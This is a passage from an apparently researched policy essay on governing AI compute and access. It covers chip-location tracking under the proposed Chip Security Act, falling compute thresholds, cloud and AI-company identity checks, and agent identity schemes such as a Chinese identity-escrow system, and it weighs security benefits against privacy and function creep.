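These options differ greatly in how much they intrude, since an audit is an occasional visit while a signal can become a permanent record. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version of the bill that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026, which leaves the choice to the Commerce Department. The department would have a year to impose a mechanism, and could later require "enhanced" ones without another vote in Congress. Whenever a mechanism failed to confirm that a chip had stayed out of prohibited countries, the failure would have to be reported to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces the department's export controls. BIS could also keep a register of the location and end-user of every advanced chip exported.

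Rehman, a blogger with no legal background, thinks the bill is too weak. Smugglers could move chips before a scheduled audit, and the enhanced mechanisms might not be compulsory until about four years after the bill becomes law. The original version gave the department 180 days, rather than a year, to impose the basic mechanism.

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic representative from Illinois who cosponsored the bill, told MIT Technology Review in November that the reaction of Nvidia's representatives in private technical discussions was "yeah, of course we can do this", though they had never put anything in writing. Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked for confirmation, so Foster is the only source for this account.

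Nvidia's next step supports him. On 30 November it announced that it would require neoclouds (companies that buy AI chips mainly to rent them out) outside the United States to use a tool called Fleet Intelligence. The tool lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits, and already covers more than 100,000 of Nvidia's data-centre AI chips (GPUs). It relies partly on the time that messages take to travel, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). But Voltgrid News reports that the tool also depends on signed reports that work only on Nvidia's Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, so the association may have been right about older chips.

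*Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reports that lawmakers moved in July to add the bill and two other chip measures to the National Defense Authorization Act. One of those two measures would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. Congress has passed this defence bill every year for more than half a century, so proposals that might fail alone have a better chance as part of it. *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (Political Wire, 2026) reports that Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed the chip measures for the first time on 3 December. Faisal reports that congressional leaders needed no one else's approval.

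As of 5 December 2026, the Chip Security Act was not yet law. It will probably pass with the defence bill, but the final provisions on deadlines and the register are uncertain.

### How far the process has gone

Members of Congress, rather than those being monitored, asked for chip tracking. The bill applies to chips abroad, so many of the firms it affects have no vote in the United States, like drivers passing through a town whose cameras they never approved. Compute monitoring therefore doesn't meet the condition that people asked for the system or joined it freely, although American voters could support it to protect themselves.

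Monitoring is already becoming less voluntary. Nvidia introduced its monitoring programme, Fleet Intelligence, as an option in 2025, and within about a year made it a requirement for neoclouds abroad. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* relays a report that cloud providers must join the programme to qualify as official partners. Nvidia has not said when the requirement takes effect or what happens to a neocloud that declines. But its best chips are scarce, and people will register to get them, as they did to get British ration books.

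Supporters are also suggesting new uses before the law has passed. Rehman wants the register to be compulsory partly because its records could help verify a future international treaty on AI. Foster plans a stricter bill for 2027 that would require a licence to operate advanced GPUs, with a check before a chip could connect. Chip location records would then help determine which chips may run.

Volokh's argument that a system built for one purpose is easier to use for a second applies here, since a chip that can already prove its identity is much easier to license. A treaty or a licence might be a good idea, but each deserves a debate about its own drawbacks, separate from the one about smuggling.

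Export controls have widened quickly. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, traces how the Biden administration began in October 2022 with a policy it called "small yard, high fence", meaning strict rules for a few products. Buyers got around the rules through other countries, and within about two years the government had proposed to regulate exports of advanced chips to the whole world. Each gap in a narrow rule was a reason to widen it, so the expansion required no hidden plan. The process can also reverse, as it did when the Trump administration dropped the worldwide framework in May 2025.

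Others could obtain the records. Nvidia describes Fleet Intelligence as a tool for customers to use in audits, and Voltgrid News notes that the company has not said whether BIS will get the data outside audits. *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report that Nvidia also asks neoclouds who their customers are before it allocates chips, and that it can take chips back if a data centre runs late. Nvidia declined to comment. If the report is right, one company can see many of the customers who rent advanced compute and can decide which neoclouds grow. A government could later demand the same lists.

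### Falling thresholds

The best protection for ordinary people is that compute monitoring applies only at very large scale. Sastry and colleagues estimated that fewer than one in 400,000 chips produced in 2022 were AI chips for data centres. Renting enough compute for 10²⁶ operations would have cost at least $100 million in 2024, more than any individual, university laboratory or start-up could afford.

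This protection is weakening. Sastry and colleagues note that each year better algorithms reduce the compute needed to reach any given level of ability. When Biden's order set its threshold in 2023, no known training run had reached it. Ball adds that many thresholds would have missed "reasoning" models, which go through a second large round of training after the main one, even though these models were plainly among the most capable in the world. A rule meant to cover such models needs a lower threshold, which would bring in more users.

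Suppose a regulator wants a report on every model as capable as one that now takes 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train. Suppose better methods cut the compute required to a quarter each year, while the price of compute stays the same.

| Years from now | Operations needed | Cost of training |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 × 10²⁶ | $100 million |
| 1 | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | $25 million |
| 2 | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | $6.3 million |
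| 3 | 1.6 × 10²⁴ | $1.6 million |
| 4 | 3.9 × 10²³ | $390,000 |

At first the rule covers a handful of very rich companies. After four years it covers many universities and medium-sized firms, although the regulator's aim hasn't changed. Cheaper chips would speed this up. Ball expected the cost of any given AI ability to fall about tenfold in a year, so the example is fairly conservative.

Leaving the threshold at 10²⁶ does not solve the problem. Ball points out that a fixed threshold covers more firms over time, because models that are exceptional today soon become ordinary. The same thing happened with the $10,000 limit for reporting cash transactions, as inflation brought in payments of lower real value. A fixed compute threshold could therefore miss an efficient model at the frontier while burdening a growing number of companies whose models are far behind it.

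Al Ramiah and colleagues propose that an expert panel regularly revise the threshold, using tests of what models can do. If a model reached a given score with less compute than before, the panel could lower the threshold. They cite the EU's AI Act, which lets the European Commission update its threshold without the full approval of Parliament. This is sensible for a fast-moving technology, but monitoring could then reach thousands of new users without a vote. Sastry and colleagues recommend a review at least once a year that can loosen controls as well as tighten them. Such a review would help only if someone on the panel had a reason to argue for loosening.

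Whether the threshold has to fall depends on what the regulator is worried about. If it is worried about the few companies at the frontier, it can monitor them instead of each training run. Ball recommends regulating firms rather than models. Sastry and colleagues expect a small number of developers to keep building the most capable models for as long as extra compute keeps improving them, so these firms should remain visible as large users of compute, and regulators would have few firms to watch.

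Compute is a poor guide for finding every model that could do serious harm. Sastry and colleagues give the example of AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than people can and took fewer than 10²³ operations to train. They accept that compute monitoring cannot reliably reach models this small. A government that tried would have to watch chips in ordinary offices and laboratories, and the monitoring would lose the narrow scope that made it less worrying than other systems.

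### Backdoors

Ball accepts that inspecting computations on the chip itself would have one advantage. A chip could check for malicious use of any model, including models released for anyone to download, whose developers cannot see how people use them. He rejects the idea because it would amount to "a government-mandated security vulnerability" in all the most advanced AI hardware. At worst, it would be a backdoor through which a government could watch all the AI computing on those chips.

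Ball cites American telephone networks as a precedent. A law required phone companies to build in access for police wiretaps, and in 2024 reporters found that hackers linked to China had broken into wiretap systems. Ball also warns that people would move their work to uninspected hardware, and that foreign rivals would have another reason to develop their own chips, after which the controls would no longer affect them.

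Nvidia has made a similar argument in public. On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned the company to explain alleged security risks in the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features. Days later Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, published a blog post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.*, which said the company's chips had none of these and should not have them. He distinguished hardware that an outsider can control from optional software that the owner controls, such as a service for finding a lost phone.

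Fleet Intelligence was acceptable by that standard when customers could decline it. It will become mandatory for neoclouds outside the United States, though customers will still run the tool themselves. Nvidia has not announced any way to use it to shut down their chips. China's suspicions also show that a tracking rule can reduce trust in an exporter before anyone has built a backdoor.

Ball's objection is strongest against inspecting computations and against remote limits. It is much weaker against a location check, in which the chip signs a random number and reveals none of its users' data. Even so, a register of locations would be valuable to thieves and hostile governments, and it might be kept by BIS, which Ball describes as underfunded and dependent on outdated computer systems.

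### Checks that reveal very little

A year before Ball, Sastry and colleagues had already called careless monitoring of workloads "potentially disastrous" for privacy and human rights. They propose checks that reveal as little as possible and would exclude consumer devices and small amounts of compute. They would use these controls only against harms so large that no one could pay for them afterwards. They also want legal limits on what regulators can ask for, protection for whistle-blowers and review by courts.

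The technical part of the proposal borrows from nuclear arms control, where inspectors can confirm that an object is a warhead without learning its design. During training, a chip would keep a secure log of its work. The developer would later show inspectors evidence that matches the log, and the regulator might receive only a yes or no on whether the run followed the rules. The regulator would never see the data or the model.

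If this worked, it would answer much of Ball's worry about surveillance, but it is not ready. In 2024 Sastry and colleagues called many of the mechanisms nascent and described what the checks could do "if feasible and secure". In September 2025 Al Ramiah and colleagues still thought some mechanisms, especially those requiring hardware changes, could not yet be deployed. Nvidia's signed reports, which are already in use, show which chip is replying and help establish its location, but not what kind of work it is doing. A legislature that required workload checks now would probably have to accept checks that reveal more.

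A one-bit check also limits only what an authority learns. The regulator still writes the rule behind the yes or no, and could change it from "fewer than 10²⁶ operations" to "fewer than 10²⁴" or "run by an approved company" without learning anything more about anyone. If the chip stops working when the answer is no, its owner can lose the use of it even if the check is perfectly private. The Canadian judges' safeguards had a similar gap. They restricted what banks could tell the police but left open what protects customers from having their accounts frozen.

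For remote limits, the number of people who must agree therefore matters more than how much they can see. Heim and colleagues discuss sharing a "start switch" for the riskiest training runs among several parties, just as some nuclear weapons need more than one person's authorisation. The effect depends on the voting rule. Suppose five independent parties each refuse 10% of safe runs and approve 10% of dangerous ones.

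| Rule | Safe run blocked | Dangerous run allowed |
|---|---|---|
| One party decides | 10% | 10% |
| All five must approve | 41% | 0.001% |
| Three of five must approve | 0.9% | 0.9% |

Requiring all five to approve is best if a single dangerous run could be catastrophic, but it gives every party a veto over lawful work. A majority rule rarely approves a dangerous run or blocks a safe one. Under either rule, the figures are accurate only if the parties judge independently. If all five take instructions from the same government, the chance that they block a safe run returns to 10%, and that government can switch off any data centre the scheme covers.

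## Identity checks on customers of cloud computing and AI models

Checking a chip's location does not identify someone who rents it over the internet, but the cloud provider that rents it out knows who is paying. Governments have therefore begun to ask cloud providers to check their customers' identities, much as banks do. AI companies have also started to verify some of the people who use their models. Cloud checks can be limited to a few very large buyers, while checks on AI accounts could eventually affect anyone who wants to use a capable model.

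### Egan and Heim's proposal

Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, pointed out that American cloud providers had no duty to verify customers' identities before renting them advanced AI chips. They wanted the government to create one, but only for customers using about as much compute as it took to train GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. Training GPT-4 cost an estimated $50 million, so the duty would have covered a handful of developers. The scheme would work in five steps:

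1. Count. The provider converts the chip-hours on a customer's bill into a total number of operations.
2. Warn. It takes note when a customer reaches 50% and then 80% of the threshold. A customer who reaches 100% without passing the identity check loses access.
3. Identify. The provider collects the company's registration details and the names of its directors. For key staff and anyone who controls the company or owns at least 25% of it, the provider also collects date and place of birth, nationality, home address and a government ID number.
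4. Report. The provider tells the government about customers who match an official "high-risk" profile.
5. Suspend. The government can order the provider to pause or stop serving a customer who breaks the rules.

If the threshold is 2 × 10²⁵ operations and each chip performs 10¹⁵ a second, a customer who rents 5,000 chips would reach it in about 46 days, with warnings after 23 and 37 days. Egan and Heim expected few borderline cases, because most customers use far less compute than a leading developer. Orders this large usually go through a sales team, so the provider would know about them in advance.

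Egan and Heim mainly argued that renting out chips gives a government finer control than selling them, because a provider can cut off access at any time, while an exported chip cannot be recalled. They therefore opposed a blanket ban on Chinese customers and preferred to watch for dangerous uses. Providers would not have to read customers' data, but without reading it they would find it hard to verify what a customer is doing. Training a model and running one can both take a lot of compute, so Egan and Heim suggested telling them apart by indirect signs, such as how the customer wants the chips connected.

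Some criteria in the high-risk profile are definite, such as appearing on a sanctions list, but others are loose. A provider could report a firm because a senior manager is affiliated with a research institution in a "country of concern", or because much of the firm's data goes there. A report would not automatically end the service, but the proposed requirements would not make the provider tell the customer about the report or let them challenge it.

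Egan and Heim also planned for new uses from the start. They called the scheme a "flexible foundation" and suggested that providers could later confirm that a developer followed required safety practices before renting it compute. Al Ramiah and colleagues go further and include customer checks in their proposed worldwide system for halting large training runs. These authors describe such uses openly, so people can debate them in advance. But once a provider has verified every large customer, a government could add any of these conditions with little extra work.

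### American rules since 2021

The United States first sought identity checks on cloud customers to stop foreign hackers from renting American servers anonymously. In January 2021, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to make cloud providers verify and record who opens accounts. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 extended the policy to AI by telling the department to require reports when foreign customers trained large models that hackers could misuse.

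The department proposed a rule covering both aims in January 2024. According to *Proposed Requirements to Mitigate Risks Posed by Malicious Use*, providers and their foreign resellers would have had to run customer identification programmes, and the government could have restricted malicious users' access. The identity checks had no compute threshold, so they would have reached far more people than Egan and Heim's scheme. The checks targeted foreigners, but a provider has to ask every customer to learn who is foreign.

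Trump's own 2021 order survived his revocation of Biden's, but the proposal does not appear to have become a final rule. Lawmakers then turned to Chinese companies that rent chips they are not allowed to buy. In January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 369–22 for the Remote Access Security Act, which would let Commerce regulate remote access to controlled technology. *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) explains that the department had not counted renting out computing power as an export. The bill was still moving through Congress in late July, according to Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026). *US Lawmakers Target China AI Loophole with Cloud Security Act* (2026) describes a milder bill from June that would let providers report suspected misuse voluntarily.

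The administration acted before Congress did, with an export rule of 19 November 2026 that uses the government's existing power over chip shipments to limit how much compute data centres can rent to Chinese companies without a licence. Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", an official measure of chip speed. That is roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Running at top speed for a year, those chips would perform about 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations, close to common estimates of what GPT-4 took to train. A provider cannot avoid the rule by splitting the work between linked data centres.

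The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires data centres to investigate their customers' direct and indirect owners. The rule depends mainly on where a customer's parent company is based, whereas Egan and Heim wanted to target particular risks. Officials will still judge licence applications case by case, and the rule exempts the recommendation systems that shops and social media companies use. Data centres that already serve customers covered by the rule have 90 days to get a licence.

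The public can comment until January, two months after the rule came into force. The bureau said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, who had never seen that happen before. Officials outside the responsible agency wrote a rule that applies worldwide, during a period when Congress has spent most of a year discussing who should control remote access.

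### Checks that AI companies have adopted

AI companies have also set up their own checks. OpenAI requires organisations to verify their identity before using its latest models. In *OpenAI Requires Identity Verification For Access To Its Latest Models*, Forrester expected this to involve photo ID from a permitted country and thought one aim was to block malicious developers.

Cybersecurity gives companies a stronger reason to ask who someone is. An attacker trying to break into a hospital's network and a tester hired by the hospital may type the same question, so a model that refuses it fails the tester and one that answers it helps the attacker. OpenAI therefore began a programme in February 2026 that gives verified defenders fuller answers. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models* reports that OpenAI later added tiers for people willing to prove more about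 themselves. OpenAI and Anthropic have also offered vetted life-science researchers exemptions from safeguards against biological weapons.

OpenAI's help pages list the current rules for its cyber programme, now called Daybreak. Individuals must be at least 18 and have a paid plan and a physical security key. They must also pass a government ID check, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. Some regions are excluded. The higher of the two tiers, Daybreak Red, requires separate approval, and the most specialised model requires a further approval. Anyone who fails can still use ordinary ChatGPT.

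OpenAI's appeal process for identity verification is weak. Support staff cannot overturn a decision or explain the checks behind it, although some applicants get another attempt. After a fault in its verification process, OpenAI removed access from the affected accounts. It apologised and invited the users to reapply, but did not promise to restore their access.

Anthropic began asking some Claude users for identification in April 2026, according to Gadget Review's *Claude Users Could Be Forced to Verify With Government ID*. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* explains that a request may appear when someone uses certain Claude capabilities or during routine checks. The user photographs a physical government ID and may have to take a live selfie. Someone who fails can try again and then contact the company. Users whose accounts are banned can appeal through a separate form.

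An outside firm, Persona Identities, collects and holds the images. Gadget Review reports that it also makes biometric templates of users' facial geometry. Anthropic decides how long Persona keeps the records, but Anthropic's help page doesn't list a retention period. Anthropic staff can view the records when necessary, for example to review an appeal. Anthropic does not train its models on the data and will disclose it when legally required.

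Anthropic first promises to use identity data only to confirm who someone is, but later on the same page adds "to meet our legal and safety obligations". The addition allows much more, since safety obligations can grow. Still, Anthropic told users about legal disclosure when it asked for their documents, whereas Singaporeans learned of the police's access to TraceTogether only after most of them had joined.

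### Why attacks strengthened the case

AI-assisted attacks gave these checks a clearer purpose. On 24 November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise in such attacks since September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*. Banning an attacker's account achieves little if he can open another with a new email address. Few people have many passports, so an identity check makes bans harder to evade. Defenders also need strong tools to find and repair flaws, and a company can release those tools sooner if it can limit them to people it has vetted.

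The attacks cannot have prompted the checks, because OpenAI and Anthropic had both introduced them by the spring. Forrester's *Anthropic’s Claude Rolls Out End-User Identity Verification* already linked Anthropic's decision to growing abuse by cybercriminals and to coming regulation. The companies and security agencies have led the demand for checks, and there is little sign that ordinary users asked for them.

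The checks would also have stopped only some of the autumn attacks. The British agency found that attackers were using cheap open models, which anyone can run without an account, and illegally resold access to models. OpenAI's security key makes resale harder, because a buyer needs the physical key as well as the password. But a reseller could keep the key and send other people's requests through his own account.

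### Ten dangerous customers in 100,000

Suppose an AI company has 100,000 customers, of whom 10 are dangerous. Its check catches 90% of the dangerous customers and wrongly flags 1% of the others. It would flag 9 dangerous customers and about 1,000 harmless ones (1% of 99,990). If the company refused everyone it flagged, it would turn away about 111 harmless customers for each dangerous one.

That could still be worthwhile if the danger is great enough. Suppose each wrongful refusal costs a customer $1,000 in lost work. Wrongly refusing 1,000 people then costs $1 million, so stopping nine attackers is worth it if each would have done more than about $111,000 of damage. One serious attack on a hospital could cost far more. But if six of the nine switch to another model, the refusals stop only three, and each of those three would have to do more than about $333,000 of damage.

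As with a bank's alerts, a flag is more useful as a reason to look again than as grounds for refusal. If a reviewer spends 20 minutes on each of the 1,009 flagged customers, the work takes about 336 hours, or eight weeks for one person. If the reviewer clears 95% of the harmless customers and mistakenly clears one of the dangerous ones, the company would refuse 8 dangerous customers and 50 harmless ones. Appeals that restored access to 40 of those 50 would leave 10 people wrongly refused. Human review and appeals therefore take little work compared with the harm they prevent, as long as the reviewer has better evidence than the software had.

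The same check works far better on a small group with a higher share of dangerous customers. Suppose 50 companies rent enough chips to train a leading model, and one of them is dangerous. On average the check would flag 0.9 dangerous companies and 0.49 harmless ones, so about two flags in three would be right. This supports Egan and Heim's decision to check only the largest buyers. It is also a reason not to lower the threshold, since each reduction adds mostly harmless customers.

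A 90% catch rate is optimistic for a check that mainly confirms identity. A passport doesn't show what someone plans to do, so an attacker with no record will pass, as the September 11 hijackers did at their banks.

### How the checks compare with banking

| | American banks | Cloud providers under Egan and Heim's scheme | AI companies' own checks in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must pass | Everyone who opens an account | Customers near the compute threshold | Some ordinary users, and people who want restricted abilities |
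| Who sets the rules | Congress and regulators | The government | The company |
| Number of providers | Thousands | A few large ones | A few for the strongest models |
| After a refusal | The bank may give no reason | The proposal includes no appeal | Another attempt or a form, depending on the company |
| Substitutes | Another bank, or cash | Buying chips, or a foreign provider | A rival's model, or an open-weight one |

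A bank that wrongly refuses a customer usually does more harm than an AI company that does the same today, because people can hardly live without a bank account. A person who fails OpenAI's cyber check loses fuller answers to certain questions but can still use the rest of ChatGPT. Mistakes by AI companies would do more harm if employers came to expect workers to have the restricted abilities, or if companies required identification for every account.

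Competition protects AI users less than bank customers because there are only a few companies to try. These companies might also start sharing information. Egan and Heim suggested that cloud providers do so because a customer could split a large project between several of them, much as criminals split cash deposits to stay below $10,000. They recommended techniques that let providers compare customers without revealing their full lists. Even with this privacy protection, every provider could receive the same warning about a wrongly flagged customer, as with the five banks that shared one list.

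Penalties can make cloud providers more likely to refuse customers. Egan and Heim want meaningful penalties for providers, noting that American banks largely ignored their reporting duties until 1985, when regulators fined the Bank of Boston $500,000 and reports rose sharply. But if providers are fined only for serving dangerous customers, they will drop doubtful ones, as banks have dropped money-transfer firms. A rule could counter this by also penalising refusals that providers cannot justify.

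### Who decides who may use a general tool

The case for these checks is strongest for large cloud customers, who are few, can afford lawyers, and already give the same information to their banks. Restrictions can target one customer, and the government can lift them as easily as it imposes them. But a government that can suspend a service at any time has a lot of power over a customer whose business depends on it. Canada's banks restored frozen accounts within days, but the freezes had already put pressure on the protesters. An AI developer that lost its compute for a month could lose its customers or its place among the leaders, even if it won an appeal.

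The case for identity checks is weaker for ordinary AI accounts. People use the same model to write software, study medicine and draft complaints about their government, so a company that decides who may use it affects far more of a person's life than one that decides who may rent 5,000 chips. The company can set and change its rules without a vote. Users may trust its current managers to refuse only criminals, but a later owner would inherit the verified names, and a government could press a handful of companies to refuse service to its critics.

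Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own hardware, reduce this danger. Someone every company refuses can still use one, although it will usually be less capable than the best closed models. But attackers can use these models too, which limits how much safety the checks can provide. To close that gap, a government would have to restrict the publication of such models or inspect the chips that run them. It would then be monitoring many people who had never opened an account with an AI company.

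## Identity schemes for AI agents

An AI company that checks passports knows who opened an account, but the customer's agent may then deal with shops, banks and booking sites that have never seen the passport. Agent identity schemes would let those businesses learn whether anyone is responsible for the agent and, in some designs, who that person is. Of the three current proposals, this one is most like the earlier registers, because a record of an agent's actions largely shows what its owner wanted.

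### Why agents are hard to trace

Suppose a swindler's agent sells fake concert tickets to 300 people for $100 each. The ticket site bans the agent's account, but the swindler can start another agent in minutes for almost nothing. The buyers have lost $30,000 and have nobody to sue.

Agents with honest owners can be hard to trace too. *AI Agents & Agency in the Internet Ecosystem* (Tang and Saadé, 2026), a white paper funded by Microsoft, points out that a person may give an agent a broad goal and let it choose the steps, which can take hours and involve other companies' systems and other agents. If something goes wrong, no single click or command shows who approved it. Tang and Saadé want records of where an agent came from, what its owner allowed it to do and the circumstances in which it acted, so that investigators can follow how authority passed from one agent to the next.

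CEPS's *AI agents cannot be governed without their own digital identity* (2026), from a Brussels think tank, calls on the European Union to build an identity system for agents, arguing that rules mean little if nobody can attribute an agent's actions. It also warns that coordinated manipulation of public debate will be harder to detect without such a system. To help detect manipulation, the system would have to cover agents that post opinions, so people who used an agent to write their comments might have to register before posting. South Korea's Constitutional Court struck down a real-name rule that put a similar burden on people who posted online.

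Think tanks, identity firms and governments are leading the demand for identity schemes for AI agents. There is little sign so far that the public is asking for them.

### Four designs

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan et al., 2024) proposes an identifier for each instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session. It would work a little like an aircraft's registration number, letting anyone dealing with the system look up its safety certificates, for example, or whom to contact to shut it down. The identifier would not have to name the user. Chan and colleagues thought it most useful where a system could have a large effect on the world, as when it makes payments or contacts people.

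In *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, South and colleagues (2025) extend the login systems behind "sign in with" buttons, adding a digital token that describes the agent and another that records what the user has allowed it to do. A traveller might let her agent spend up to $300 on a flight to Madrid. The airline would check this limit before selling a ticket and refuse a $900 purchase. This could prevent some harm, as well as show who authorised the purchase.

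Commercial "know your agent" registries verify who owns an agent and publish its identity and track record, so that strangers can decide whether to trust it. He et al. give the identity firms Vouched and Trulioo as examples. Companies such as Okta offer a related product that registers every agent a business uses, links it to a human sponsor and logs what it does. *Binding Agent ID* (Lin, Zhang et al., 2025) proposes tying the owner to the exact program that ran. It argues that without traceable accountability, agents must either remain "downgraded tools" or risk abuse.

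Proof-of-human credentials show only that a real person is behind an account. *Personhood Credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) proposes that an issuer give each person one credential. The holder could prove to a website that she has a credential without revealing which one, and the site would see a pseudonym that works only on that site. Sites could then limit each person to one account, or to a few agents, so someone who wanted to run 10,000 fake supporters would need thousands of people's credentials.

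The issuer still has to make sure that nobody gets two credentials, which usually means collecting some data about everyone who applies. World, which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, co-founded, checks for duplicates by scanning people's irises. In 2024 Spain's data protection authority ordered it to stop collecting this data in the country.

| Design | Who issues it | Who checks it | Who can revoke it |
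|---|---|---|---|
| Identifier for an AI system | The company that runs the system | Anyone dealing with the system | The same company |
| Delegation from a user | The user, through her login provider | Services the agent uses | The user or the login provider |
| "Know your agent" registry | A private identity firm | Shops, platforms and other agents' owners | The firm |
| Proof-of-human credential | A government or other trusted body | Websites | The issuer |

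Being able to withdraw the authority she delegated to her agent protects a user if the agent misbehaves. A registry can also protect other people from the agent, but it gives a private firm power over whether they will deal with the agent.

### How China's national system works

The system that He and colleagues describe hides the owner from every business the agent deals with. It is a form of identity escrow, an arrangement in which a user stays anonymous to the parties she deals with while an authority can reveal her identity under set conditions. For a shopkeeper called Mei whose agent orders stock, it would work like this:

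1. Verify the owner. Mei opens an app from the State Information Center (SIC), a public body under China's economic planning agency. The app sends her to the online identity service of the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police. The ministry checks her identity, including her face, and sends SIC a confirmation and a reference number, say R7, without her name. Mei does this once. Any other service that used the ministry's check would get a different number for her.
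2. Link the agent. Mei installs a connector program from SIC on the device where her agent runs. The agent creates a pair of cryptographic keys, keeps the private one and registers the public one. SIC records that this key belongs to R7 and issues a credential confirming that a verified person is responsible for the agent.
3. Give it an address. The China Internet Network Information Center (CNNIC), which runs the country's internet domain registry, issues the agent a public address that looks like an email address.
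4. Show proof. When a wholesaler's website asks, the agent generates a fresh proof from its credential. The wholesaler learns that the agent has a verified owner and keeps the proof as a record of the call.
5. Trace the owner. If the agent commits fraud, a legal authority can order SIC to hand over the reference number, then order the ministry to say who R7 is.

Companies prove their identity through the government's business register instead of the ministry's service. Much of their information is already public, so the split matters mainly for individuals.

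### What the split protects

The wholesaler doesn't have Mei's name, so it can't sell or leak it. To link her to her ordering agent, a thief would need to copy both SIC's records, which show that R7 owns the agent, and the ministry's, which show that R7 is Mei. If each agency independently had a 2% chance of such a theft in a year, the chance of both in the same year would be 0.04%. A single database with the same security would expose everything in one theft.

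Government orders are not independent in this way, because one authority can send them to both agencies. He et al. say that Chinese authorities can lawfully do so and that the design cannot prevent it, which leaves only law and policy to stop an improper request. He et al. also accept that the state could combine the records in bulk if the law allowed it. A computer could do this very quickly, so the split slows down identifying one person but hardly protects a whole population. An invader who captured both agencies would gain the same ability, as the German occupiers did with the Dutch register.

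The police ministry is one of the two agencies and the one most likely to want a trace, so in practice an investigator may need help from only one outside organisation.

The owner would not learn that someone had traced her. Each agency can log its own step, but nobody can currently combine the two logs to check a whole trace, because anyone who could would also be able to identify people. The system's privacy therefore makes abuse harder to detect. Mathematical methods could resist abuse better by making it impossible to reveal a name unless several parties cooperate. He and his colleagues concede this, but say these methods would require rebuilding the national identity service, and that the state would probably appoint the parties anyway.

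Their test for identity escrow is whether courts credibly constrain the authority that does the tracing. If not, they advise, "do not deploy escrow here". They decline to apply the test to China, saying that doing so needs a legal analysis beyond their expertise. Officials in Henan turned depositors' health codes red without asking a court, which is discouraging evidence.

He and colleagues are insiders. The first author runs a company that co-developed the system and owns shares in the joint venture that operates it, and his co-authors work for state bodies, including SIC and CNNIC. Outsiders cannot inspect the system, so readers have only the authors' word for its benefits. The authors' admissions are more credible than their claims about benefits, because they had reasons to omit them.

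### Safeguards against new uses

He and colleagues expect pressure for function creep. Officials who start by tracing agents in serious crimes could move on to minor infractions, civil disputes and routine surveillance. The design would not stop this, because it lets through whatever the law permits. They recommend three safeguards:

- an independent oversight body with real power to enforce its decisions
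- regular reviews and expiry dates for the authority to trace people
- published totals of how many traces officials have made

The system does not yet include these proposals. Publishing totals would take little effort and would show whether tracing was growing. But He and colleagues say that some figures are government data that they may be able to publish only as ranges or not at all.

Every service that asks for proof records which agent called it and when. The wholesaler needs these records in case of a dispute, but a tax inspector could also use them to estimate how much stock Mei buys.

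### Has it launched?

He and colleagues wrote in July 2026 that the system was built and would open to the public between July and September. No public report of its launch seems to have appeared by early December.

On 26 June, Chinese regulators released seven national standards for connecting AI agents, including a unified identity system (Cao, *AI agents get ‘digital ID cards’ under China’s first connectivity standard*, 2026). According to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology's *AI Enters the “Era of Collaboration”!* (2026), registration providers give each agent a unique code and can suspend or revoke it, and two agents must verify each other's identity before they interact. Yicai's *给“AI”发身份证！国内首个智能体互联标准体系发布* (2026) reports that providers had issued more than 2,000 codes by late July.

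In September a state research institute, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, opened a trial identity centre for agents in Xiamen, following one in Beijing. One of its officials said that people need to know who an agent is, whom it represents, what it may do and who is responsible for any harm. He also called the network a strategic need that would give China more influence over the rules, according to Xinhua's *厦门智能体可信互联中心启动试运行* (2026).

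CNNIC and the technology company Alibaba Cloud launched another platform in October that issues "digital passports" to agents. IT168's *阿里云联合中国互联网络信息中心推出国内首个智能体可信基础设施平台* (2026) does not list the police ministry or SIC among the participants, so the platform may be separate from the system He and colleagues describe. China appears to be trying several schemes at once, and it is unclear which will prevail or whether all of them will hide the owner's name from businesses.

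### Matching records across 20 services

Linkability is how easily someone can tell that separate records belong to the same person or agent. If an agent uses the same identifier at 20 services, any two of them (190 possible pairs) can match its records by comparing logs. Using a separate identifier for each service prevents this kind of matching.

Matching can identify someone by combining facts that reveal little separately. Suppose an agent's owner lives in a city of one million people. A delivery firm's records place her in one of 100 equally populated districts, which leaves 10,000 candidates. A professional website shows that she is a pharmacist, like one resident in 500, and a pet insurer's records show that she owns a parrot, like one in 250. If these traits are unrelated, only 0.08 residents on average would share all three by chance (1,000,000 ÷ (100 × 500 × 250)). The owner is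 almost certainly the only person who fits, though no single service could have narrowed the list below 2,000.

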